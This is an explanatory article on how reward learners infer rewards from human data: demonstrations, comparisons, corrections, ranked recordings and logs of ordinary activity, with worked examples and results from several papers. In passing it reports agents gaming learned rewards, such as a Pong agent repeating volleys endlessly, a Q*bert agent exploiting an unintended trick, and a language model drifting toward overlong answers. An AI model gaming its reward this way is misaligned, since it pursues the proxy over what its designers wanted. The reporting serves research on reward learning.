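# Human observation data for reward learning: recorded trajectories, offline datasets and live demonstrations

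## What does a reward learner observe, and what can it infer?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses what people do, or how they judge behaviour, to infer a function that scores behaviour. Engineers then train an artificial agent to score as highly as possible on that function. Reward learning is part of reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. In a game with a points total, the points can serve as the reward. Programmers have found it hard to write a formula whose maximum is considerate driving or a用tidy kitchen, and an agent that maximises the wrong formula can become very good at something nobody wanted. Inferring the formula from human behaviour is an alternative to writing it by hand.

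A reward learner can observe human behaviour in several forms. People may rate stored runs of an agent, or researchers may record people at their ordinary work. A laboratory may download a fixed dataset, or it may ask someone to demonstrate the task live, sometimes while the learner is still training. These forms differ in price and in what a learner can infer from them.

### One delivery in five terms

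A bicycle courier carries a parcel from a depot to a customer. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, such as the courier's position, the direction of the one-way streets, and whether a gate is open. An *action* is what the courier does in a state, such as turning left. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, here one delivery. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action in each state, or the probability of each action. A courier who always turns left at the church has a different policy from one who turns left there two days in three.

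A *reward* is a function that assigns a number to each step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) writes the reward as R(s, a, s′), where s is a state, a is the action and s′ is the state that follows. A trajectory's score is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A delivery is short enough that we can ignore discounting and just add the numbers.

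A learner can use a hundred recorded deliveries in two ways. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded actions, so it turns left at the church because the couriers did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which turning left was sensible, perhaps one that penalises distance and riding over grass. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also argued, in a passage that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes, that a reward function is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a policy.

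The difference matters when the city closes a street. A copied left turn into the closed street is useless, but a learned penalty on distance still ranks the remaining routes, and a planning program can search for the best one. However, learning the reward requires a model of how people choose and of where each action leads, while behaviour cloning needs neither. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model travellers' routes, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) also warn that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences, and that a reward which reproduces today's traffic may still mispredict the response to a toll or a closure. Similarly, when a cloned policy succeeds at a task, the result shows that the recordings were good enough to copy, but not whether anyone could have inferred the right reward from them.

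### Sorting the data

Labels such as "offline" and "demonstration" answer different questions about a dataset, and it is easier to ask the questions separately.

What a reward learner can infer from a trajectory depends on who acted. If a person rode a route, the ride is evidence of what that person wanted. If a delivery robot rode it, the trajectory shows only the robot's policy, and the human evidence is whatever rating, ranking or correction someone adds afterwards.

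What a learner can infer from behavior depends partly on whether the person was teaching. A courier showing a trainee the way may ride slowly and avoid the shortcuts she takes when alone. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak. One of their examples of leaked information is a pair of shoes lined up at a front door. Somebody put effort into arranging them, so their position is evidence about what that person likes.

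The day's orders, a researcher with a test course, or the learner itself may determine the situation in which a person makes a choice. The learner does so when it stops at a junction and asks which way to turn. The situation limits what any choice can reveal, as the arithmetic below shows.

If data can still be added during training, the learner can request more to fill gaps as they appear, including those it meets when small mistakes lead it onto streets that no recording covers. Otherwise, it has to learn from the data it already has.

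A reward learner's inferences depend on what the equipment recorded. A satellite trace gives a courier's positions but not the alternatives the courier saw. Video may show hands on the handlebars but not how hard they pull. Tran and colleagues add that error in the trace is not the same as randomness in the courier's behaviour. If a learner mistakes a jump in the signal for a detour, it will infer a reason for a detour that never happened.

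| Kind of evidence | Who acted | Was the person teaching? | Who chose the situation | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded agent trajectory with a later rating | Agent | Yes, while rating | Whoever ran the agent and picked the runs to show | The agent's states and actions, and the rating |
| Ordinary-activity recording | Person | No | The person's daily life | Video, positions or logs, often without usable actions |
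| Live demonstration | Person | Yes | Usually the researcher or the demonstrator | The performance, with actions if the person steers the robot |
| Interactive query | Learner, up to the request | Yes | Learner | The expert's action in that state |
| Intervention | Agent, then person | Partly; the first aim may be to prevent damage | The agent's conduct and the person's timing | The takeover and what the person did next |
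| Preference comparison | Agent or person | Yes | Whoever picked the pair | Which of the two the person preferred |

The rows in the table overlap. For example, a person who compares two stored runs of a robot supplies a preference comparison about recorded agent trajectories. "Offline dataset" has no row of its own because any data in the table becomes an offline dataset when collection stops. A live demonstration that a laboratory saves to disk keeps the same content, including the signs that the person was trying to teach, but once collection stops it is no longer possible to ask the person for another.

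*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback more finely, along nine dimensions. Three describe the person: whether they mean to evaluate, instruct or describe, or have no such intention; whether they express the feedback explicitly, as with a button press, or implicitly, as with a gesture; and whether they volunteer it or answer a request. Three describe the interface: whether the feedback concerns one thing or a relation between several; whether it addresses particular behaviour, a general feature or the context; and whether its target is something the person observed or imagined. The last three matter for fitting a model: how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how many values it can take, and whether it is the only source of reward.

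In this scheme, a demonstration is an instruction that does not refer to another run and usually covers a whole episode. A comparison evaluates one observed run against another and has only two possible values. Corrections are harder to classify. Metz and colleagues list them under observed behaviour because the person reacts to what the agent has just done, but they also describe the person as imagining a better sequence that has not happened. The scheme also separates volunteered feedback from answers to a request. Where people can speak up at any time, silence may count as mild approval, and an unprompted complaint should carry extra weight. None of the nine dimensions covers whether more data can be added, so that question has to be considered separately.

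### Behaviour as a choice among options

To get from any of this to a reward, the learner needs an assumption that connects the two. The one that Jeon and colleagues propose covers most of the table. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that people tend to choose options with higher reward, without always managing it:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in the choice set

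Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. Every option is equally likely at β = 0, and the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1 as β grows. Researchers call a person who fits the formula Boltzmann-rational. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by assuming only that the person settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β.

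The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each candidate reward is, given the observed choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate, multiplies that by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

What varies from one kind of evidence to another is the choice set:

- For a demonstration, it is every trajectory that the person could have performed.
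- For a comparison, it is the two trajectories on the screen.
- For a correction, in which someone pushes a moving robot off its course, it is every push that the person could have given at that moment.

The reward is defined over trajectories, so when a person pushes the robot, the learner has to translate the push into a trajectory before it can assign a reward. Jeon and colleagues call this translation a grounding function. For a push, the function smoothly bends the planned path through the robot's new position, keeping the path's start and end fixed. Demonstrations and comparisons need no translation when the person's options are already robot trajectories.

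Jeon and colleagues illustrate the effect of the choice set with a small grid in which a robot must reach a goal and can cross or avoid a rug. A demonstration gives evidence about whether the goal is worth reaching, because its choice set includes all the paths that end elsewhere, and the person took none of them. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal gives no such evidence, and neither does a correction, since every path it can produce still ends at the goal.

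A demonstration is informative because the person has, in effect, chosen one path from all those available, a set too large for anyone to list and ask a person to rank. But the learner never observes this set. It has to assume which paths the person could have chosen, and if that assumption is wrong, its inference about the reward will be wrong too.

### Three routes and a lawn

Suppose the courier has three routes and the learner has only two candidate rewards. Under reward 1, she cares only about distance. Under reward 2, she also dislikes crossing a lawn, which carries a penalty of 3.

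| Route | Length | Crosses the lawn? | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes | −2 | −5 |
| B | 4 | No | −4 | −4 |
| C | 6 | No | −6 | −6 |

The learner assumes β = 1 and starts with even odds on the two rewards. The courier takes route B. Under reward 1, the exponentials for A, B and C are 0.1353, 0.0183 and 0.0025, so B had a probability of 0.0183 ÷ 0.1561, or 0.12. Under reward 2, the exponential for A falls to 0.0067 and the others are unchanged, so B had a probability of 0.67. The updated probability of reward 2 is 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.12), or 0.85. One delivery shifted the odds this far because the courier did not take A, the only route that the two rewards score differently.

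Couriers usually choose one turn at a time, but for a task like this one, modelling the choice of turns gives each route the same probability as modelling the choice of a whole route. Tran and colleagues set out this result, which holds when each action has only one possible outcome and the trip ends at its destination. If the traveller chooses each turn by the same exponential rule, counting what lies beyond the turn, the probabilities of the turns multiply to the probability of the route. Suppose the depot has two exits, one to the lawn and one to a road that later forks into B and C. Under reward 1, the road is worth the logarithm of the sum of exp(−4) and exp(−6), about −3.87. The courier takes the road with probability 0.133 and then B with probability 0.881. The product is 0.12, the same as in the whole-route model.

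Suppose that a fence closed the lawn that day. The choice set is then B and C, and B has a probability of 0.88 under both rewards, so the learner stays at even odds. The satellite trace is identical to the one from the open day. A learner whose model omits the fence will therefore still move to 0.85 and infer a preference for staying off the grass that the courier may not have.

This problem is common in studies of real traffic. Tran and colleagues point out that analysts do not observe which paths a traveller considered, and that a badly constructed set of alternatives can bias the estimates. In their example, a parent drives around a toll road. The parent may dislike the price, but the cause could equally be a school deadline, a missing vehicle, poor information, congestion or a gap in the satellite record. A sufficiently flexible reward function can represent any of these as a preference.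 Tran and colleagues recommend keeping the parts of the model separate, so the modeller should represent a closed road as part of the environment rather than as a road that people strongly dislike.

With comparisons, the learner doesn't have to guess which options the person saw. A person prefers B to A with probability 0.73 under reward 2 and 0.12 under reward 1, so observing that preference raises the probability of reward 2 to 0.86. The demonstration gave almost the same result, because C was unlikely to be chosen under either reward. A person prefers B to C with probability 0.88 under both rewards, so observing that preference doesn't help the learner tell them apart. The useful pair is obvious with three routes but not with long trajectories and many candidate rewards, and whoever picks the pairs has a good deal of influence over what the learner can infer.

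If a robot sets off along A, and a person can only leave it there or correct it by pushing it onto B, a push gives the same 0.86 as the comparison. If other pushes are possible, they enter the denominator, so the learner also needs their rewards.

The answer also depends on β, which represents how carefully the courier chooses and which the learner usually has to assume. The original delivery by route B raises the probability of reward 2 to only 0.67 if β is 0.5, but to 0.98 if β is 2. Repeated observations also require an assumption. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate observations, assuming that they are independent once the reward is fixed. Under that assumption, a second day on route B raises the probability from 0.85 to 0.97. If the courier rides B on Tuesday because she rode it on Monday, the second ride is not an independent choice, and 0.97 is too high.

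### Why unlimited behaviour can fit many rewards

Two candidate rewards make the problem look easier than it is. A practical learner searches an enormous space of functions, and many of them fit any given behaviour equally well. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as the central difficulty of IRL. Their condition for a reward to fit is that, in every state, the expert's action is worth at least as much as any other action, assuming that the expert's policy continues afterwards. A reward that is the same constant everywhere passes the test for every policy, because every action ties for best. So the learner can watch the courier for ever and still be unable to exclude the theory that she wants nothing at all. (In a task that ends on arrival the constant has to be zero. A fixed charge for each minute on the road would favour the short route.)

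Among the rewards that fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell preferred one that separates that policy as far as possible from worse policies. This is a sensible convention for choosing a reward, but it adds no evidence that the chosen reward is the person's own.

The reward-rational choice model is better at ruling out the constant reward. If the courier were indifferent, the model would predict that she rides each route a third of the time, which a long record with B on two days in three contradicts. Her occasional lapses are therefore informative, provided that the model of lapses is right. Other ambiguities remain however much data there is. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same. Giving the courier ten points when she reaches a bridge and taking them back when she leaves it changes the rewards for individual steps but not the total for any route, so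 her choices stay the same. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential of this kind.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of evidence leaves ambiguous about the reward, even with infinite data. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations leave potential shaping undetermined, and so do noisy comparisons between whole trajectories, so long as the potential is equal at all starting points. Noisy comparisons between fragments of any length, down to single steps, leave almost nothing undetermined except the reward for steps that can never happen. Comparisons with noise can be more informative than comparisons without it. If a person always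 prefers B to C, the learner can infer only their order, but if the person prefers B 88 per cent of the time and β is 1, it can also infer that the gap between them is two units. Skalse and colleagues note that this result depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise.

The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. To find the best policy in the same environment, a learner can use any reward that has the same best policy as the true one, and Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are sufficient for that. The ambiguity can matter when the reward is used in a different environment. In their framework, the reward for a step can depend on where the step leads, so a learned reward can fit every observation from the old environment and still be essentially unconstrained wherever actions lead to different results in the new one. For example, watching a courier make deliveries in a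 city without a bridge can't show how much the courier would value using one. Watching the same person in several different environments narrows the range of possible rewards.

All these theorems assume that people behave as the learner supposes. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational, and more data does not correct a wrong assumption. For example, if the courier rides B for three days because of a fence missing from the learner's model, the learner will assign probability 0.99 to her caring about the lawn.

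## How do recorded agent trajectories become evidence about reward?

A stored run of an agent becomes evidence about reward only when a person judges it. Engineers usually collect these judgements in a loop. They run the agent, store its trajectories, cut them into short segments, select some, and ask people to rate or compare them. They fit a reward model, here a neural network that assigns a number to each step, so that the totals for the segments agree with the judgements. They then train the agent against that model and store the new trajectories it produces as it improves.

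In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this loop up to deep neural networks, using seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, or answered "tie" or "can't tell". They made 5,500 comparisons for each game and 700 for each robotics task. Each answer took three to five seconds, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

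On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. The games were harder, and although agents improved in most of them, the agent trained on human comparisons never beat the first level of Q*bert. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

The method's main attraction is that people can judge behaviour they can't perform. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips. Few people could have demonstrated a backflip by controlling the robot.

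### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The fit uses the choice model from the previous section with two options. If R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, a training program minimises the following loss, summed over all the comparisons:

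loss = −[m₁ × ln P(1 preferred) + m₂ × ln P(2 preferred)]

Here m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, and the values are swapped if they chose clip 2. Both are one half if the person called it a tie. Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs that people could not compare.

Suppose the model's reward totals are 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. It then predicts that a person will choose clip 1 with probability 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the person chooses clip 1 and 2.13 if they choose clip 2. Training therefore raises the predicted rewards for steps in preferred clips and lowers them for steps in rejected clips. A single comparison doesn't show which step affected the choice, so learning this requires many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

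A single careless click can add a lot to this loss. If the totals differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is 10, about as much as from 79 correct answers to the pair above. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 0.05 and limits the loss from one comparison to 3.

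Comparisons between clips of equal length also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward at every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. As with the courier's fixed charge per minute, the constant matters only if runs can differ in length. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, but for a different reason. An episode that stops when the robot falls over lets the agent learn that falling is bad, even if no person has judged it.

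### What the rater sees

Segment length determines how much context the rater has and how precisely a judgement can be assigned to particular steps. On the robotics tasks, it took many more comparisons of single frames than of clips to reach the same result. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, while beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length. They suspect that short clips of Q*bert were too confusing to judge, which might explain why the method failed on that game.

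Raters also can't judge what the video doesn't show. The standard reward for the simulated robots includes a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torque isn't visible in the video. On a physical robot, the omission could lead to damage, because judgements of video don't train a reward model to penalise movements that look fine but strain the motors.

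The written instructions matter as much as the clips. Raters of the games had to play for five minutes first, then judge only the events in the clip, ignoring how many lives the player had left or which level it had reached. Consequences that come after the clip ends therefore affect the judgement only if the rater anticipates them. For a robot arm reaching towards a dot, the instructions ranked staying at a middling distance above being near for part of the clip and far for the rest. With that rule, the researchers made a decision about the shape of the reward before anyone had watched a clip. When contractors follow such instructions, their answers are evidence about what the instructions' writers wanted, though how good that evidence is depends on how closely the contractors paid attention.

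Sometimes the filtering helped. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting agent beat a comparable one trained on the game's own score. The score-trained agent seldom passed a car by chance, so it had little to learn from. A four-legged robot called Ant also learned better from people than from simulated comparisons based on its true reward, apparently because the raters had instructions to prioritize standing upright. In both cases people supplied a reward that was easier to learn from, which is not the same as recovering the original one.

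### Which clips, and from when

People can't compare every pair, so researchers need a way to select which pairs to show them. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They reasoned that comparing a pair on which all three models agreed would add little information. They describe this method as a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

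The age of the clips made a clearer difference. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A program replaced the human rater and answered according to the true reward, so the answers were correct, but the agent still learned badly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The early clips came from an agent that could hardly play. The reward model fitted to them captured part of the true reward, and as training continued, the agent reached situations that the clips did not cover.

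In the main experiments, a quarter of the robotics comparisons were of behaviour from an untrained agent, and the rest were collected during training at a decreasing rate. For the games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 judgements, so those about outdated behaviour gradually dropped out.

### Learning from runs that are all bad

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, showed that old recordings of a poor agent can be quite useful if someone ranks them, although the Pong result suggests that such recordings are nearly useless. Most IRL methods look for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour nearly optimal, so an agent trained on that reward ends up about as good as the recordings. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains why one recording ranks above another.

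Suppose a delivery robot has three stored runs of 12, 10 and 8 kilometres, which a person ranks from worst to best. A reward equal to minus the distance fits this ranking and would rate a 4-kilometre route above all three runs. But a reward for staying close to 8 kilometres also fits, and it would favour an 8-kilometre detour over the 4-kilometre route. T-REX works when the network learns something like the first reward, which the ranking alone can't guarantee. The ranking does rule out a reward that is zero everywhere, since that would make all the runs equal.

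The method uses the Bradley-Terry loss on fragments of the ranked runs. Each fragment inherits the rank of its run, so some labels are wrong, because a bad run can contain good fragments. For most of the games, Brown and colleagues chose pairs in which the fragment from the better run came no earlier in the game than the fragment from the worse run. This avoided comparing a late stage of a bad run with the opening of a good one, and it encouraged rewards that rise as the game progresses. The method needs no record of the agent's actions, and nobody has to answer questions while the new agent trains.

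For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 runs by partly trained agents and ranked the runs by their true scores. The last column below shows the new agent's average score in the best of three training runs.

| Game | Average recorded score | Best recorded score | Agent trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
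| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

The agent beat the best recording in seven games out of eight, but this does not show that T-REX recovered the right reward in all seven. Brown and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true score on runs much better than any it had been fitted to. The two agreed well in five games but less well in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. The Q*bert score was the most impressive in the table, but the agent had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that appears in none of the recordings. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a decisive result, much as it was in the experiment with early comparisons.

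Results on simulated robots were also mixed. For two of the robots, T-REX used as few as nine poor runs to produce agents that travelled well beyond the best recording. For Ant, it had more runs to learn from but did worse than the best recording in one of two tests. Brown and colleagues supplemented the learned reward with a hand-written penalty on joint forces, which a viewer can't see. Earlier methods for learning from failed runs needed more human input. Brown and colleagues report that one required someone to sort failures into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short, and another required labels for success and failure and a list of the features that mattered.

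These rankings came from the true score, which a real project wouldn't have. Brown and colleagues therefore showed the Atari recordings in pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the most common of six answers for each pair. The workers' answers ranked about 63 to 88 per cent of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. The trained agent still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. In a separate test on a simulated robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of pairs. It also beat the best human run in three games out of five when trained on recordings of novice human players ranked by true score.

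Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the robots' runs by date, assuming that an agent improves as it trains. This worked about as well as the true ranking for most levels of quality, but it involves no human judgement. The runs improved because the agent was training on the true reward, so their order carried some information about that reward. The method would also apply to a person who is visibly practising a skill, provided they improve. A later method, *TROFI* (2025), applies the T-REX loss to a fixed dataset in which only some trajectories are ranked.

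### Six kinds of simulated feedback

A person could add other kinds of feedback to a recording besides comparisons. To find out how these perform, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, fitted reward models to six types of feedback on recorded behaviour. A program, not a person, generated all of this feedback from the true reward or from the behaviour of well-trained agents.

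The recordings came from agents at 20 stages of training, so that they included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. Metz and colleagues built five datasets for each environment. Each dataset had 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps or, for the two descriptive types, 10,000 clusters of similar steps.

| Feedback | How the program produced it | How the reward model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted segments into ten bands by total reward | Matched the number |
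| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher total and left out near-ties | Bradley-Terry loss |
| Demonstration | Ran expert agents from a stored starting point and kept the best run | Bradley-Terry loss, against random behaviour |
| Correction | Paired that expert run with the weaker original | Bradley-Terry loss |
| Description | Gave the average reward for a cluster of similar steps | Matched the number |
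| Descriptive preference | Picked the better of two clusters | Bradley-Terry loss |

Metz and colleagues then trained new agents on the fitted models in ten environments: six with simulated bodies that walk, hop or swim, one with a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three with driving tasks. They collected no further feedback during training.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, but the order changed with the environment, and demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. For the swimming robot and Ant, agents trained on the learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Across the environments, other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice, although comparisons still worked relatively well when Metz and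 colleagues reduced the amount of feedback.

The success of descriptions reflects how they were simulated more than how people would give them. Each of the 10,000 simulated descriptions gave the average true reward for a small region of the state space, which is close to supplying the reward function itself. A person would have to assign a number to a particular combination of joint angles and forces, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect. Their simulated ratings are also idealised because they follow the total reward exactly, whereas people tend to rate behaviour relative to what they expected of the agent.

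The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was a poor guide to how well the trained agent performed. On the six simulated bodies, most types of feedback yielded rewards that correlated closely with the true one, but demonstrations and corrections did not. The correlation was high for Ant, where the agents were mediocre, and lower for a simulated humanoid, where the agents came close to the experts, especially with demonstrations. So neither measurement can replace the other, and an agent's good score is weak evidence that its reward model would be right in another environment.

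Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the underlying rewards and derived the feedback again. The fitted models generally moved further from the true reward as noise increased. By this measure, ratings and comparisons worsened most, descriptions were more stable, and demonstrations, which had matched the true reward less well to begin with, changed less. The trained agents were often surprisingly robust. Moderate noise sometimes improved them, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the model from giving weight to tiny differences between segments. The paper gives conflicting accounts of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The main text describes feedback on this task as more susceptible to noise, while the appendix counts the task among the more robust.

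This noise is also milder than human error. It mostly reverses comparisons between segments of similar quality, and Metz and colleagues concede that it may understate errors from misclicks and misunderstandings. It degrades demonstrations by adding small random changes to the recorded states and actions, whereas a person who demonstrates badly takes the robot through different states. Brown and colleagues' workers, who got more than a third of the pairs wrong in the worst game, are a better guide to how a rater might perform on an unfamiliar task.

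### Marking moments in a replay

When both clips in a comparison are bad, the person still has to prefer one or call a tie, and more accurate raters would not fix this. Poole and Lee (2026) raise this objection in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* and propose that people judge individual moments instead. The objection is strongest against methods that train a policy directly on the preferred clip. Methods that learn a reward can in principle produce better behavior than either clip shows, as T-REX did, but they still have to extrapolate the reward to that behavior.

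In Poole and Lee's navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal by a prescribed route, either diagonally through a central corridor or around the edge. Leaving the route led the agent into hazards it could not detect. People recorded up to 50 good demonstrations of each route, plus 50 imperfect ones that circled the goal without reaching it. A human evaluator then watched the imperfect recordings and pressed one key when the movement followed or headed for the route and another when it strayed. Because people react late, each key press also applied to the preceding 600 milliseconds. Unlike a person who intervenes, the evaluator never took over the controls, so the evaluation could happen long after the recording.

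The marks adjust a policy directly, without a reward model. Training penalizes the policy in proportion to the probability it assigns to an action the evaluator marked bad. When the evaluator marked an action good, the penalty applies to the probability of all the other actions. Poole and Lee add this penalty to the loss of an existing imitation method, so the policy learns from both the demonstrations and the marks.

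When the strongest of the four imitation methods tested had only ten good demonstrations, the marks raised its success rate on the corridor route from 86 to 95 per cent and cut the share of steps spent in hazards from 15 to 2 per cent. On the edge route, success rose from 59 to 71 per cent and hazardous steps fell from 24 to 10 per cent. Few of the imperfect recordings went near the edge, so the evaluator had little good behaviour to mark there. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 98 per cent in misaligned behaviour, comes from a simulated swimmer, where a program supplied the marks.

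Nearly all the benefit came from the negative marks, and removing the positive ones from the navigation task made almost no difference. The number of marked recordings mattered more than including positive marks. When only a fifth of the imperfect recordings were marked, the policy was barely better than with no marks.

Poole and Lee also gave the same marks to two other methods on the corridor route. One treated each mark as a reward, and the other added up the marks in each segment and turned the totals into comparisons. With ten good demonstrations, these methods succeeded 52 and 57 per cent of the time, less often than the imitation method without any marks. This suggests that a key press meaning "this is wrong here" is a poor substitute for a number that an agent can add up over a whole run. The result doesn't establish that key presses are useless for reward learning, because the algorithms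 differed in other ways.

### Stored and fresh language-model responses

Language model developers use the same procedure with text instead of video. The prompt is the starting state, the response is the trajectory, and a person chooses between two responses. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups the Atari experiments with the training of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Text comparisons are easier to interpret because both responses start from the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues' clips usually began in different situations, so a rater could confuse a lucky position with good play.

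People may judge stored responses, perhaps written by other models, or fresh samples from the model in training. If a person judged one stored explanation of a tax rule clearer than another, that judgement remains evidence about what the person values, whichever model wrote the explanations, and any number of developers can reuse it. However, its relevance to the model in training can change.

Suppose the stored responses are all between 50 and 300 words long, and raters mostly preferred the fuller ones. A reward model may then learn to score longer answers higher. Training against it can push the language model towards 2,000-word answers, and the stored comparisons can't correct this because none of them covers answers of that length. A few comparisons between new 2,000-word answers and 300-word ones would expose the error. The endless volleys in Pong arose in the same way, although an experiment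 on a video game doesn't show how large the loss would be for a language model.

Fresh samples also have a limitation, because a model's responses may become more alike as training proceeds. If every fresh answer is polite, choosing between them can't show how much politeness is worth, just as comparing two paths to the same goal couldn't show whether the goal was worth reaching. Stored responses from a range of models, including bad ones, provide the missing variety. Brown and colleagues give a similar reason for using recordings of poor play, which cover parts of the state space that a skilled player never visits and so help the reward model learn what to avoid. A developer who can collect both kinds of judgement can therefore use stored responses for breadth and fresh comparisons for whatever the model has recently started to do.

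## What can be learned from recordings of people's ordinary activity?

A person's behaviour is evidence about reward even if nobody judges it afterwards. Companies and researchers therefore record people doing things they would have done anyway, such as playing games, driving to work, answering email or sewing shirts. Nobody has to stop and teach, so an hour of recording can cost little, and many hours are available. What a learner can infer from these recordings depends first on what the equipment captures, especially whether it captures actions.

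Game replays are the most complete recordings. A replay file from the strategy game StarCraft II stores the players' commands, and anyone with the game can run them to reconstruct the match. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to predict the commands in 971,000 replays. Before any further training, it ranked above 84 per cent of human players. This was behaviour cloning, and the researchers had little need to infer a reward because nearly everyone who enters a ranked match wants to win. A replay doesn't record the player's reasons, so a feint and a panicked retreat can look the same.

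Driving logs can also include actions if the equipment is connected to the car. *A Commute in Data* (Schafer, Santana and colleagues, 2018) provides 33 hours of commuting along one stretch of Californian motorway, with road video, satellite positions and readings from the car's internal network. Such a log does not record where the driver was looking or whether she was late. It contains even less information about the surrounding traffic, because the equipment records how other cars move but not how their drivers use the pedals.

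Chat logs, which record what the user typed and what the language model answered, are most informative when the user edits a draft, because a learner can treat the edit as a preference for the new version over the old one. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built an agent that reads a user's edits, writes a short description of the preference that would explain them, and uses the description when it drafts the next text. They simulated the users with another language model, so their results don't show how much can be learned from real people's edits. People also often copy a draft elsewhere before changing it, so a draft with no logged edits may mean that the user was satisfied, gave up, or edited it somewhere else.

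### Meta's record of its employees' computer use

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the internal memo, first reported by Reuters, which limited the software to a list of work applications and websites. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) and wanted the data to train agents that operate a computer. Its models performed poorly on basic operations such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and Meta told employees in the memo that they could help just by doing their daily work.

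Unlike video, a log of this kind contains the exact actions, but its record of the states is less complete. The learner can learn little from a click without knowing what was displayed at that point on the screen, and occasional images will miss many of the menus that open and close between them.

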